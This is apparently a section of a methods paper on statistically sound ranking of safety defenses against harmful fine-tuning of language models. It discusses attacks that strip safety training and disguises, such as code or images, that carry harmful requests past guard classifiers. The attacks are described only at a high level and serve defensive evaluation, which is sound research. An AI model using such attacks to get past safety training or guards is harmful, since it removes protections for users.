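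To show that two defenses are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declare the defenses equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. A 90% interval is correct because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. Researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick one just wide enough to contain the interval.

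Gros and Gleave used this test to check that their prompt layouts didn't change how models graded ordinary answers. The margin was 5 percentage points on two of their three tasks. Most layouts passed. In a few cases, the observed change was only 3 or 4 points but the interval crossed the margin, so they reported that they could not rule out a difference.

The comparison between Booster and BECON after 20 epochs is also undecided. With the unpaired standard error, the 90% interval for the difference between the two checkpoints runs from 0.7 points in BECON's favour to 7.0 in Booster's. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also extends beyond 5 points, so we can't conclude that the models are equivalent within that margin.

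Showing that two defenses are equivalent can take more runs than showing that they differ. If RepNoise and BECON had the same mean at the raised learning rate, researchers would need about 138 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. For two defenses with standard deviations of 1 point, about five runs each would be enough to show equivalence within 2 points.

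## Ranking several defenses at once

Suppose three defenses have true harmful scores of 10, 11 and 12, and each measured score has a standard error of 1 point. An experiment will rank the first defense ahead of the second 76% of the time, and the second ahead of the third equally often. It will rank all three correctly only 54% of the time. A ranking is correct only if every comparison in it is correct, so a mistake becomes more likely with each added defense.

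Significance tests have a similar problem. If five methods were equally good and researchers tested all ten pairs at the 5% level, they would find at least one false difference in about 29% of studies. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten pairs needs a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine learning conference and found that only a few each year made such a correction.

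### Five methods in nine settings

The main table in the BECON paper gives harmful scores for five methods in nine settings, one for each combination of three models and three harmless tasks. Each score is an average over three seeds. The results below show each method's average rank across the nine settings, where rank 1 is the lowest harmful score in a setting.

| Method | Mean rank | Mean harmful score | Settings won |
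|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.11 | 7.3 | 8 |
| Booster | 2.11 | 13.2 | 1 |
| Lisa | 2.78 | 18.7 | 0 |
| No defense | 4.33 | 31.9 | 0 |
| Vaccine | 4.67 | 36.2 | 0 |

The Friedman test, which Demšar recommends for such tables, checks whether the mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If all the methods were equally good, every order would be equally likely in every setting, and each mean rank would be close to 3. With k methods, N settings and mean ranks R, the test statistic is

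χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) · [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4]

The Friedman statistic is 32.3. Its maximum is 36, which would mean that the methods ranked in the same order in all nine settings. The p-value is about 0.000002, so at least some of the methods differ.

To find out which ones, Demšar describes the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

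CD = q · √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

where q is 2.728 for five methods at the 5% level and already allows for the ten comparisons. The critical difference is 2.03. BECON and Booster are both separated from Vaccine and from no defense. But BECON leads Booster by only 1.00 and Lisa by 1.67, so the test does not separate the top three.

A sign test, which only counts wins, gives a different result. If BECON and Booster were equally good, each would win a given setting with probability one half, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to one would be 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 0.04. The two tests differ even more on Lisa, which has a lower harmful score than no defense in all nine settings. The sign test gives p = 0.004 for that comparison, but the gap in mean rank is only 1.56, below the critical difference.

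The correction for ten comparisons is only part of the reason, because the mean-rank test would give p = 0.18 for BECON against Booster even without it. The test compares the gap between two methods' mean ranks with the gaps that would arise if all five methods finished in random order, which can be as large as four ranks. BECON and Booster both usually finish near the top, so the gap between them is small however consistently BECON wins.

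The sign test's p-value also needs correcting for multiple comparisons, and the result depends on which pairs the researchers set out to compare. If they compare all ten, the seven pairs with nine-to-nothing records pass Holm's method. BECON against Booster comes next and would need a p-value below 0.017, so it fails. If they only test whether their new method beats each of the other four, BECON against Booster comes last and needs only a p-value below 0.05, so it passes. Researchers therefore have to choose which pairs to compare before they see the results.

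The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the gaps by size. BECON's one loss, by 0.29 points, is the smallest of the nine gaps, so p falls to 0.008 and the difference is significant under Holm's method for either question. But the test assumes the gaps are distributed symmetrically around their median, and these are lopsided, with three above 12 points and three below 1.

### Why the other methods in the table matter

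Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that the result for two methods in a mean-rank test depends on which other methods are in the comparison. They compared two classifiers on 54 datasets and tried all ten ways of adding two others from a fixed list. The mean-rank test gave a significant difference between the original two in only seven of the ten cases, although their scores never changed. The Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0002 every time.

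The BECON table has the same problem. Vaccine and the no-defense baseline take the last two places in every setting, so removing them changes none of the other ranks. But with three methods instead of five, the critical difference falls from 2.03 to 1.10, and BECON's lead of 1.67 over Lisa becomes significant.

Adding methods can also widen the gap between two others. If the weaker BECON variant with only the condition-number terms is added to the other five methods, it often finishes between BECON and Booster, and the gap between those two grows from 1.00 to 1.50 ranks. The critical difference also grows, to 2.51, so the gap still isn't significant, but it is a larger fraction of the critical difference. Benavoli and colleagues warn that researchers who include several weaker versions of their own method can exaggerate its lead. They recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, with a correction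 for the number of pairs.

### Nine settings or three models

All these tests assume that the nine settings are independent. They would not be if the three tasks for each model shared a defended checkpoint, because one lucky checkpoint would then improve all three results.

The three tasks probably shared checkpoints, though Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether they did. BECON's defense training uses harmful prompts with safe and harmful answers. It uses no data from the tasks, and its hyperparameters are the same for all three. Training a separate checkpoint for each task would have taken three times as much compute for no obvious benefit. Every setting also uses the same 699 test prompts.

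BECON's lead over Booster, in points of harmful score, depends far more on the model than on the task.

| Model | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.15 | 2.29 | 5.34 |
| Gemma2-9B | 12.26 | 14.98 | 13.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.29 |

Shared checkpoints could cause this pattern, but so could a real difference in how well BECON suits each model. Either way, the table is closer to three independent observations than to nine. Averaged over tasks, BECON beats Booster on all three models, but a sign test on three wins out of three gives a p-value of 0.25. With N = 3, the Nemenyi critical difference would be 3.52, and only BECON and Vaccine would still differ significantly.

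The paper's appendix has better evidence for BECON. On three newer models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B), BECON has a lower harmful score than Booster on every task. This brings its record to six wins on six models (sign test, p = 0.03). Three of the six models come from the Qwen family, so the results aren't fully independent either. If BECON was better tuned than Booster, it would have had that advantage on all six models, and a sign test can't detect this.

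In the paper's checklist, Nguyen and colleagues argue that their experiments are broad enough to show statistical significance. Testing more models supports that argument, but testing more tasks or attack settings on the same checkpoints supports it much less.

### Rank intervals and tied groups

Researchers can show how uncertain a ranking is by recording each defense's rank in every round of the bootstrap from the previous section, which gives a distribution of ranks for each defense. If three defenses had measured scores of 10, 11 and 12, each with a standard error of 1 point, the distributions would look roughly like this.

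| Measured score | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 11 | 22% | 55% | 22% |
| 12 | 5% | 22% | 73% |

The middle 95% of ranks runs from first to third for all three defenses. A table showing only "1, 2, 3" would hide this overlap, so reporting the defenses as tied would be more accurate.

Tied groups can overlap. In the Nemenyi results, Lisa is tied with both BECON and no defense, even though those two differ significantly from each other. Demšar points out that a method can't belong to two groups, so the correct conclusion is that the data are insufficient to place it.

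Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how often comparisons based on a few runs can mislead. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of those runs to imitate typical papers, most of which used three or five. The median score across games varied so much that one algorithm, DER, may be better than another, OTR, although the published figures suggested the opposite. They recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each game, but found that its intervals were too narrow with only three runs, the number behind the BECON averages.

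Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and varies less than the median. For defenses, though, the outliers may be the most important runs. The brittle defense described earlier, which fails in one run out of five, would have an interquartile mean of 10, as if it never failed. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which show the share of runs above each possible score. These suit defenses better, because a profile for the brittle defense would show that a fifth of its runs score above 50.

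### Which tasks and models to include

Resampling runs does not show how the ranking would change with other tasks. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Benchmark Lottery* by ranking about 55 language models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with eight tasks. Six different models came first on at least one set, and the sets produced almost 60 different top-three rankings.

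Averaged over the three models, BECON has the lowest harmful score on each task, so it would stay first for any mix of the three tasks. Second place depends on the mix. Booster beats Lisa by about 10 points on movie reviews and news, but Lisa beats Booster by 3.5 points on arithmetic. Lisa would therefore be better than Booster for a provider if more than about 74% of its customers trained on arithmetic.

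Over all nine settings, BECON's average harmful score is 5.9 points lower than Booster's, but Gemma2-9B accounts for 78% of the difference. Without Gemma, the lead would be 1.9 points. Averaging ranks instead of scores prevents one model from dominating the comparison, but it counts a win by 0.6 points the same as a win by 15. Dehghani and colleagues mention a compromise that gives methods the same rank when their accuracies fall in the same one-point bin. A similar rule that treated harmful scores less than a point apart as tied would make all three Qwen2-7B results ties.

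More recent work on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, shows that an average can hide how unstable a ranking is. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks would rank agents in the same order as the full set. It measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Rankings from random subsets agreed fairly well with the full ranking on average, but the worst correlation on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, was −0.19. Subsets of medium-difficulty tasks did better. Their worst correlation was 0.56 on SciCode and above 0.87 on every benchmark that had enough such tasks.

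Testing defenses at medium difficulty may be sensible too, but researchers would need more runs because the seed seems to matter most at intermediate attack strengths.

Picking tasks because they reproduce a known ranking is riskier. In the same study, a method that did this reached a correlation of 0.99 on one benchmark but fell as low as 0.48 on another when the set of agents changed. Similarly, attack settings picked because they separate current defenses well may rank later ones badly.

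### Ranking on harm and usefulness together

A ranking based only on harm also leaves out damage to the model. For example, the TAR checkpoint that Hossain and colleagues tested had lost general knowledge. The table compares three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Version | Worst StrongREJECT score after attack | MMLU-Pro accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.88 | 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 45% |
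| TAR | 0.76 | 18% |

A Pareto comparison considers both measures without combining them into one number. One defense dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The defenses that no other defense dominates form the Pareto front. TAR is safer than CRL but less useful, so neither dominates the other and both are on the front. CRL dominates the undefended model, but only by 0.01, which could easily be chance.

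A defense can be on the Pareto front and still not be worth using. A model whose weights have been overwritten with noise would be on the front, because nothing else would be as harmless. Researchers therefore also need to set a minimum level of usefulness relative to the undefended model. If a defense could reduce the original accuracy by at most a tenth, the minimum here would be 40.5%, which would exclude TAR.

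The BECON paper's main table allows a similar comparison of BECON with each of the other methods on harmful score and fine-tuning accuracy.

| Compared with | BECON less harmful | BECON better on both | Mixed result | BECON worse on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Lisa | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| No defense | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaccine | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

BECON beats Lisa as consistently on harm and accuracy together as on harm alone. Its advantage over Booster is less clear. Leaving out the two mixed results, BECON wins in six of seven settings, which gives p = 0.13 even if the settings are independent. Many of the accuracy differences are also under one point, so a few of these results could change with new seeds.

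A ranking by harm alone can hide a loss of accuracy. Lisa is less harmful than no defense in all nine settings, but its fine-tuning accuracy is also lower in all nine, by 0.07 to 1.8 points. Most providers would probably accept that loss for a 13-point reduction in harmful score, but the choice depends on how they weigh safety against accuracy.

When one defense has a lower harmful score but another has higher accuracy, it helps to divide the difference in harmful score by the difference in accuracy. On arithmetic with Llama-2-7B, BECON's harmful score is 5.34 points lower than Booster's, and its accuracy is 0.84 points lower. Booster is the better choice only for someone who would accept more than 6.4 extra points of harmful score to gain one point of accuracy. With Gemma2-9B, that threshold is 15.5 points.

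A defense can damage abilities that fine-tuning accuracy does not measure. Nguyen and colleagues also measured Llama-2-7B's general abilities before any attack. BECON lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 71.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 59.0% to 55.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. It barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and raised it from 38.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They report these scores only for BECON and the undefended model, so readers can't tell whether Booster or Lisa would have done less damage.

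## An evaluation protocol that would make rankings trustworthy

This protocol is for papers that rank defenses, and a paper that only shows that a new idea can work needs less. The protocol starts with written decisions because a comparison can go wrong before anyone trains a model, for example if the researchers haven't decided what kind of attacker they mean.

1. State the threat model and the estimand. Say who runs the fine-tuning, which settings they can change and how often they can try. Then choose between the mean harmful score, the worst of k runs and the chance of passing a threshold. Researchers who choose afterwards can pick whichever quantity favours their own method.
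2. Fix the decision rules. Before the final runs, publish a dated note that names the main comparison, the number of runs, the statistical test and the smallest difference that would matter. It should also say how to treat attacks that crash or leave the model incoherent. Without such a note, researchers can add seeds until the result looks good, or drop an inconvenient run as a technical failure.
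3. Use four separate sets of data, for training the defense, tuning it, attacking it and testing it. Otherwise a defense can score well because it has already seen the attack or the test.
4. Give every method the same tuning budget, including the undefended baseline, so that extra tuning doesn't look like a better method. First check that each rival's code reproduces a result from its original paper. For a fine-tuning service, the baseline's tuning can include the fine-tuning settings. For open weights it can only include the safety training, because the attacker controls the rest.
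5. Retrain each defense with at least five seeds, and attack every checkpoint at least twice with different seeds. This keeps one lucky checkpoint or one failed attack from deciding the ranking.
6. Rerun whatever a search selected, with fresh seeds and fresh prompts. The winning configuration of a defense and the most damaging attack settings both owe part of their scores to luck. Researchers who recheck surprising results should apply the same rule to wins and losses.
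7. Report every run, an interval for each difference, and tied groups where the data can't separate the defenses. Give the model's usefulness before and after the attack as well. A bare list of means makes ties look like a ranking.

These steps don't correct a biased judge. Beyer and colleagues recommend scoring the answers with several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defense. The hand check takes a few hours and no computing time.

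### Keeping the data apart

Test prompts can easily overlap with training data. Earlier papers took their safety-training and attack examples from one filtered part of BeaverTails and their test prompts from another, but Qi and colleagues, and later Nguyen and colleagues, found that all three sets overlapped.

The effect on a score depends on which sets overlap. If attack examples also appear in the defense's training data, the defense has trained on the exact texts it must resist and will probably look too strong. This can also change the ranking, because it would help Booster, RepNoise and BECON more than Vaccine, which trains only on safe answers. If test prompts appear in the attack data, the attacked model may repeat harmful answers it has memorised, which would make every defense look too weak.

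Nguyen and colleagues built new sets of 4,972 examples for training the defense and 4,986 for the attack, in addition to the 699 test prompts. They don't describe a fourth set for choosing hyperparameters. BeaverTails contains more than 300,000 question-answer pairs, so researchers could add one without shrinking the test set.

Separate examples from the same collection can still resemble each other, so Nguyen and colleagues also attacked Llama-2-7B with harmful examples from a different source, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. BECON's harmful scores were between 2.5 and 3.0 on the three harmless tasks, compared with 11.3 to 15.8 for the undefended model. BECON's protection therefore doesn't depend on familiar attack data. They didn't run the other defenses in this test, so it doesn't show how the defenses would rank.

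How researchers draw a sample matters too. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often a safety system refused harmless requests using the first 100 requests in a benchmark file. The file was sorted by topic, so the sample covered only two of its ten categories. The researchers had to repeat that part of the study with 30 requests from each category.

### Fixing the rules before a rerun

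In the same study, Zhang and colleagues chose their questions before repeating an experiment, which safety researchers rarely do. They tested guards, classifiers that screen requests before a model answers them. Attackers can get past a guard by disguising a request, for example as code or as text inside an image. The researchers added a step that translates such requests back into plain language before screening, and then a second screening of the original text.

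They tested five guards with two models, using 100 harmful requests and eleven kinds of disguise. A request counted as a success for the attacker if any of the eleven worked. After the first full run, they wrote down three questions and the rules for answering them, then ran everything twice more:

- How far do the scores move between runs?
- Does any configuration block most attacks without refusing too many harmless requests, and is the answer the same in every run?
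- Does each added layer raise or lower the attackers' success rate in the same direction every time?

The median spread across the three runs was 3.0 points for one model and 3.5 for the other, and the largest spreads were 8 and 10 points. The answer to the second question was the same in every run. One configuration came close on the first model, with an attack success rate of 48% to 50% while refusing about a third of harmless requests. No configuration came close on the second model.

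For the third question, 19 of 20 comparisons kept the same direction across runs. The exception was one guard on the second model, where preprocessing changed the attackers' success rate by +4, +13 and −3 points across the three runs. Zhang and colleagues had found that preprocessing made this guard worse. After the reruns, they limited that claim to the first model, which the first run alone would have given them no reason to do.

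These experiments involved no training, and the models always chose the most likely next word. Results still spread by up to 10 points, which is a warning for comparisons of fine-tuning defenses, where training and attack seeds add more variation. Part of the spread comes from the scoring rule, because one changed answer can turn a request from a failure into a success for the attacker. The researchers averaged refusals of harmless requests instead, and these had a median spread of only 1.0 to 1.5 points.

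The rules came after the first run, so they protected the reruns but not the original choices. Zhang and colleagues had developed the wording of the preprocessing instructions on the same benchmarks, and they acknowledge that they hadn't set their 40% limit for acceptable attack success in advance. They also tested every setting, unchanged, on 100 new harmful requests. None of the 32 scores differed significantly from the original after correction for multiple comparisons, but samples of this size can reveal only large differences.

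An audit also found that their code for four attacks and two rival defenses didn't match the published methods. They fixed the code and repeated 76 measurements. Only one of 36 comparisons changed noticeably, but the benefit of preprocessing alone was no longer significant after statistical correction in any setting. Their supplement is inconsistent about whether the reruns used the old or the fixed attack code. Checking the rival defenses' code before the final runs, as in step 4, would have avoided most of this work.

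### What existing proposals cover

Three existing proposals each contain parts of this protocol. Hossain and colleagues provide working software in TamperBench, while the other two give advice.

| Step | Hossain and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Beyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and estimand | Worst attack that keeps 90% of the model's ability | Precise, limited claims | Equal attack effort or equal success rate |
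| Rules fixed in advance | No | No | No |
| Separate data | No separate tuning prompts | Pointed out the BeaverTails overlap | Shared development and test sets |
| Equal tuning | Attack search for every model; defense search for two methods | No | For attacks only |
| Several checkpoints per defense | No | No | No |
| Repeated attacks | 40 trials with different settings | Five runs with different seeds | Several sampled answers |
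| Reporting | Worst score and average | Worst case alongside averages | Confidence intervals |

None of these evaluation protocols includes retraining a defense with several seeds. Hossain and colleagues attacked released checkpoints of five defenses, and Qi and colleagues did the same with RepNoise and TAR. These tests measure how safe those checkpoints are, but not how much safety varies between checkpoints trained with the same method.

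TamperBench's main strength is that everyone can run the same code. One script applies the chosen attacks to a model, measures harm and usefulness, and saves the results. Using the same code removes the differences between training programs that changed the results for RepNoise and TAR. TamperBench also compares its main harm measure with three others. Changes in the scores after an attack had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71, so a ranking could still depend on which measure is used.

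An error in shared code such as TamperBench would affect every comparison that uses it, so someone should occasionally repeat a result with independent code. Beyer and colleagues found that even widely used attack programs often failed to filter out inputs that no real user could send. They also report that researchers avoid existing toolkits because they are inflexible or unreliable, and that academia gives little credit for maintaining them.

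Qi and colleagues recommend making precise, limited claims about a defense. They also recommend searching the whole space of modifications it is meant to withstand, testing more than one prompt format, and looking for side effects on harmless questions.

They also test defenses that supposedly remove harmful knowledge by fine-tuning the model on unrelated data, which is useful because any knowledge that returns must still have been in the weights. After training on just 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model's knowledge of hazardous biology also largely returned after training on text that the method was designed to preserve.

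Beyer and colleagues wrote their guidelines mainly for jailbreaks. They recommend using larger and better prompt sets, running each set in full, and sampling several answers to each prompt. They also ask researchers to record technical details carefully, because the success rate of the same attack on one Llama model ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable settings. They want defense papers to always report refusals of harmless requests alongside safety.

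Much of this also applies to fine-tuning. But a jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the guidelines barely cover training seeds or how much tuning each defense received.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Nguyen and colleagues report that training on Llama-2-7B takes 2.7 hours for TAR, 2.6 for RepNoise and 5.7 for BECON. Training each defense five times would take 5 × 11.0 = 55 hours, before any attacks. Attack time depends on the settings, but this estimate assumes 15 minutes per attack, including generating and judging the answers.

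The next table divides 100 hours among the three defenses. It uses the invented standard deviations from the earlier variance example, 6 points between checkpoints and 4 between attacks on the same checkpoint, and ignores error from the choice of prompts.

| Checkpoints per defense | Attacks on each | Total hours | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 99.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 29 | 98.3 | 3.5 |
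| 5 | 12 | 100.0 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 4 | 98.0 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 100.0 | 2.3 |

Eight checkpoints with two attacks each give the most precise means, but five checkpoints with two attacks each take only 62.5 hours and have a standard error of 3.0. The remaining 37.5 hours are probably better used for tuning. Training and attacking three configurations of each defense would take 35.3 of them. The undefended baseline takes additional time, though ordinary training should be faster than any of the defenses.

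Three configurations are very few. Thirty for each defense, the number Hossain and colleagues used, would take about 350 hours, far more than the final test. Researchers could shorten the search by trying many configurations with less training and fully training only the best few. Some settings may look good early and turn out worse later, so every method should go through the same shortened search.

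The best number of attacks per checkpoint depends on the variances and on the prices:

n_A = (σ_A/σ_D) · √(c_D/c_A)

Here c_D is the time to train one checkpoint and c_A is the time to run one attack. With the values above, the formula gives about 3 attacks per checkpoint for BECON and 2 for RepNoise. If checkpoints differed by 1 point and attacks by 6, it would give 29 attacks per checkpoint for BECON.

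Researchers don't know these variances at the start, but they can get a first estimate by running two attacks on each of five checkpoints. The average variance between attacks on the same checkpoint estimates σ_A². The variance between the checkpoints' average scores, minus half the estimate of σ_A², estimates σ_D². Researchers can then give the remaining hours to the noisiest defense, provided they wrote this rule down beforehand.

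If the estimand is instead the worst of five attacks, researchers need to run at least five attacks on every checkpoint. For three defenses with five checkpoints each, that raises the total from 62.5 to 73.8 hours.

Prompts take less time than training, but using too few can waste the rest of the budget. With five checkpoints, two attacks on each and a harmful score near 30, the number of test prompts has this effect:

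| Test prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 |
| 699 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 |

These figures assume that the prompts differ as much as possible in how likely they are to get a harmful answer, so the real errors should be somewhat smaller. Even so, 100 prompts are too few for this experiment, and using more than about 700 helps little until there are more checkpoints.

### Stopping early when the gap is large

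If one defense is clearly better, researchers can save time by stopping early. But they can't test after every new checkpoint and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, because each extra test adds a chance of a false positive. A simple solution is to plan two tests and divide the 5% error rate between them, for example 1% for the first and 4% for the second.

For two defenses, the first test could come after five checkpoints of each. If every run of one defense beats every run of the other, the permutation test gives p = 0.008. With any overlap, p is at least 0.016. So the evaluator can stop if the two groups of scores don't overlap, and otherwise trains five more checkpoints of each defense and tests again at the 4% significance level.

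A comparison between two stable defenses with means 10 points apart and standard deviations of 1.5 would almost always stop at the first test. If the defenses took as long to train as RepNoise and BECON, stopping there would require 41.5 hours of training instead of 83. A comparison between RepNoise and BECON would have to continue past the first test if their scores overlapped as they did in the three-seed reruns.

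Ranking three defenses requires three pairwise comparisons, so dividing the 1% significance level equally leaves 0.33% for each. Reaching a p-value that small takes at least six checkpoints per defense, which allow a minimum of 0.002. Studies that stop early also tend to overestimate the gap between defenses, because a gap inflated by chance makes stopping more likely. Papers should therefore report when the study stopped and what stopping rule it used.

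### Cost and small laboratories

Nguyen and colleagues say they used one seed in their open-weight comparison to save compute. But they attacked five defenses at eleven settings, which took 55 attack runs. With five checkpoints of each defense and only two attack settings, they would have needed 50, though they would also have had to train four more checkpoints of each defense. Two settings with five checkpoints are more useful for determining which defense is better than eleven settings with one.

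Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small evaluations let researchers try ideas quickly and are good enough when an effect is large. One study needed only 50 prompts to show convincingly that an attack almost always worked. The protocol allows for this, since large gaps between defenses take few runs to detect and an experiment can stop early once they appear.

They answer the cost objection by arguing that a small test often moves the expense to someone else. They cite evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. Anyone who wants to compare a new method with those results has to rerun the old methods on the same prompts. Across the field, these reruns can cost more than one thorough evaluation.

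For small laboratories, memory may be a bigger obstacle than time. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, RepNoise reserved 87 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than the 80 gigabytes on a standard A100 or H100 card. A group with one such card couldn't train RepNoise even once with those settings. BECON took longer to train but reserved only 60 gigabytes.

Sharing checkpoints would help with both problems. If TAR, RepNoise and BECON each released five checkpoints, other researchers could attack each one twice in 7.5 hours, instead of 62.5 hours with training included. Each team should announce its seeds before training, since it could otherwise train twenty checkpoints and release the best five. Larger groups could also publish tuned baselines for everyone to use.

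Another objection in the same paper is that machine learning has advanced quickly despite noisy and biased tests. This is true, and the field may well find good defenses without a strict protocol, because researchers eventually drop ideas that don't work. But a developer about to publish a model's weights has to choose a defense now and can't take the weights back, so a wrong ranking matters even if the field corrects it two years later.

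### Defenses built to pass the test

If the set of attacks is fixed, designers can train defenses against it. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a jailbreak defense trained against an attack that searches for text to make the model begin its answer with a set phrase. R2D2 also resisted other attacks that aimed for the same phrases, but it remained vulnerable to an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the request and doesn't rely heavily on a set phrase.

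The protocol can keep the procedure the same while the attacks change. Benchmark organisers could publish some attack settings for development, keep others secret until the defenses are final, and replace the secret ones each year. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues added four of their eleven attacks more than six weeks after they had settled the preprocessing instructions, so those attacks couldn't have influenced the design.

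Researchers should also check whether a conclusion depends on one attack. With all eleven attacks included, none of the ten comparisons for preprocessing stayed significant after correction, while eight of the ten for the second screening did. When Zhang and colleagues left out the attack that hides requests in computer code, nine comparisons stayed significant for preprocessing and two for the second screening. Fixing the rules in advance wouldn't have prevented this, because both results follow from the same rules and differ only in the list of attacks. Researchers can repeat the analysis leaving out each attack in turn without any new runs.

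A defense that withstands fixed attacks can still fail against attacks adapted to it, so a good result under this protocol applies only to the kinds of attack the protocol included.

### A minimum standard

A paper with a small budget should compare fewer things. One model, one harmless task and one attack setting are enough, with three methods: the new defense, the strongest rival that the researchers can run, and no defense. The rest of the minimum is as follows:

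- Name the attacker, the main comparison and the test before the final runs.
- Try the same number of configurations for each method, even if that is only three, and publish the number.
- Train five new checkpoints of each method with the chosen configuration and attack each one once.
- Test on at least 500 prompts that played no part in training, tuning or the attack.
- Publish all fifteen harmful scores, the accuracy of each model and the judge's label for every answer.

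If BECON were the new defense and RepNoise the rival, this would take about 70 hours on one GPU, plus the time for the undefended model. That includes three tuning trials for each defense and assumes 15 minutes per attack.

Some groups lack the resources for even that. They can train one checkpoint of each method, attack each checkpoint five times and limit their claims to those checkpoints. Others could still use the results to decide whether a method is worth a larger test. The table should give all five scores for each checkpoint, without bolding the lowest one.
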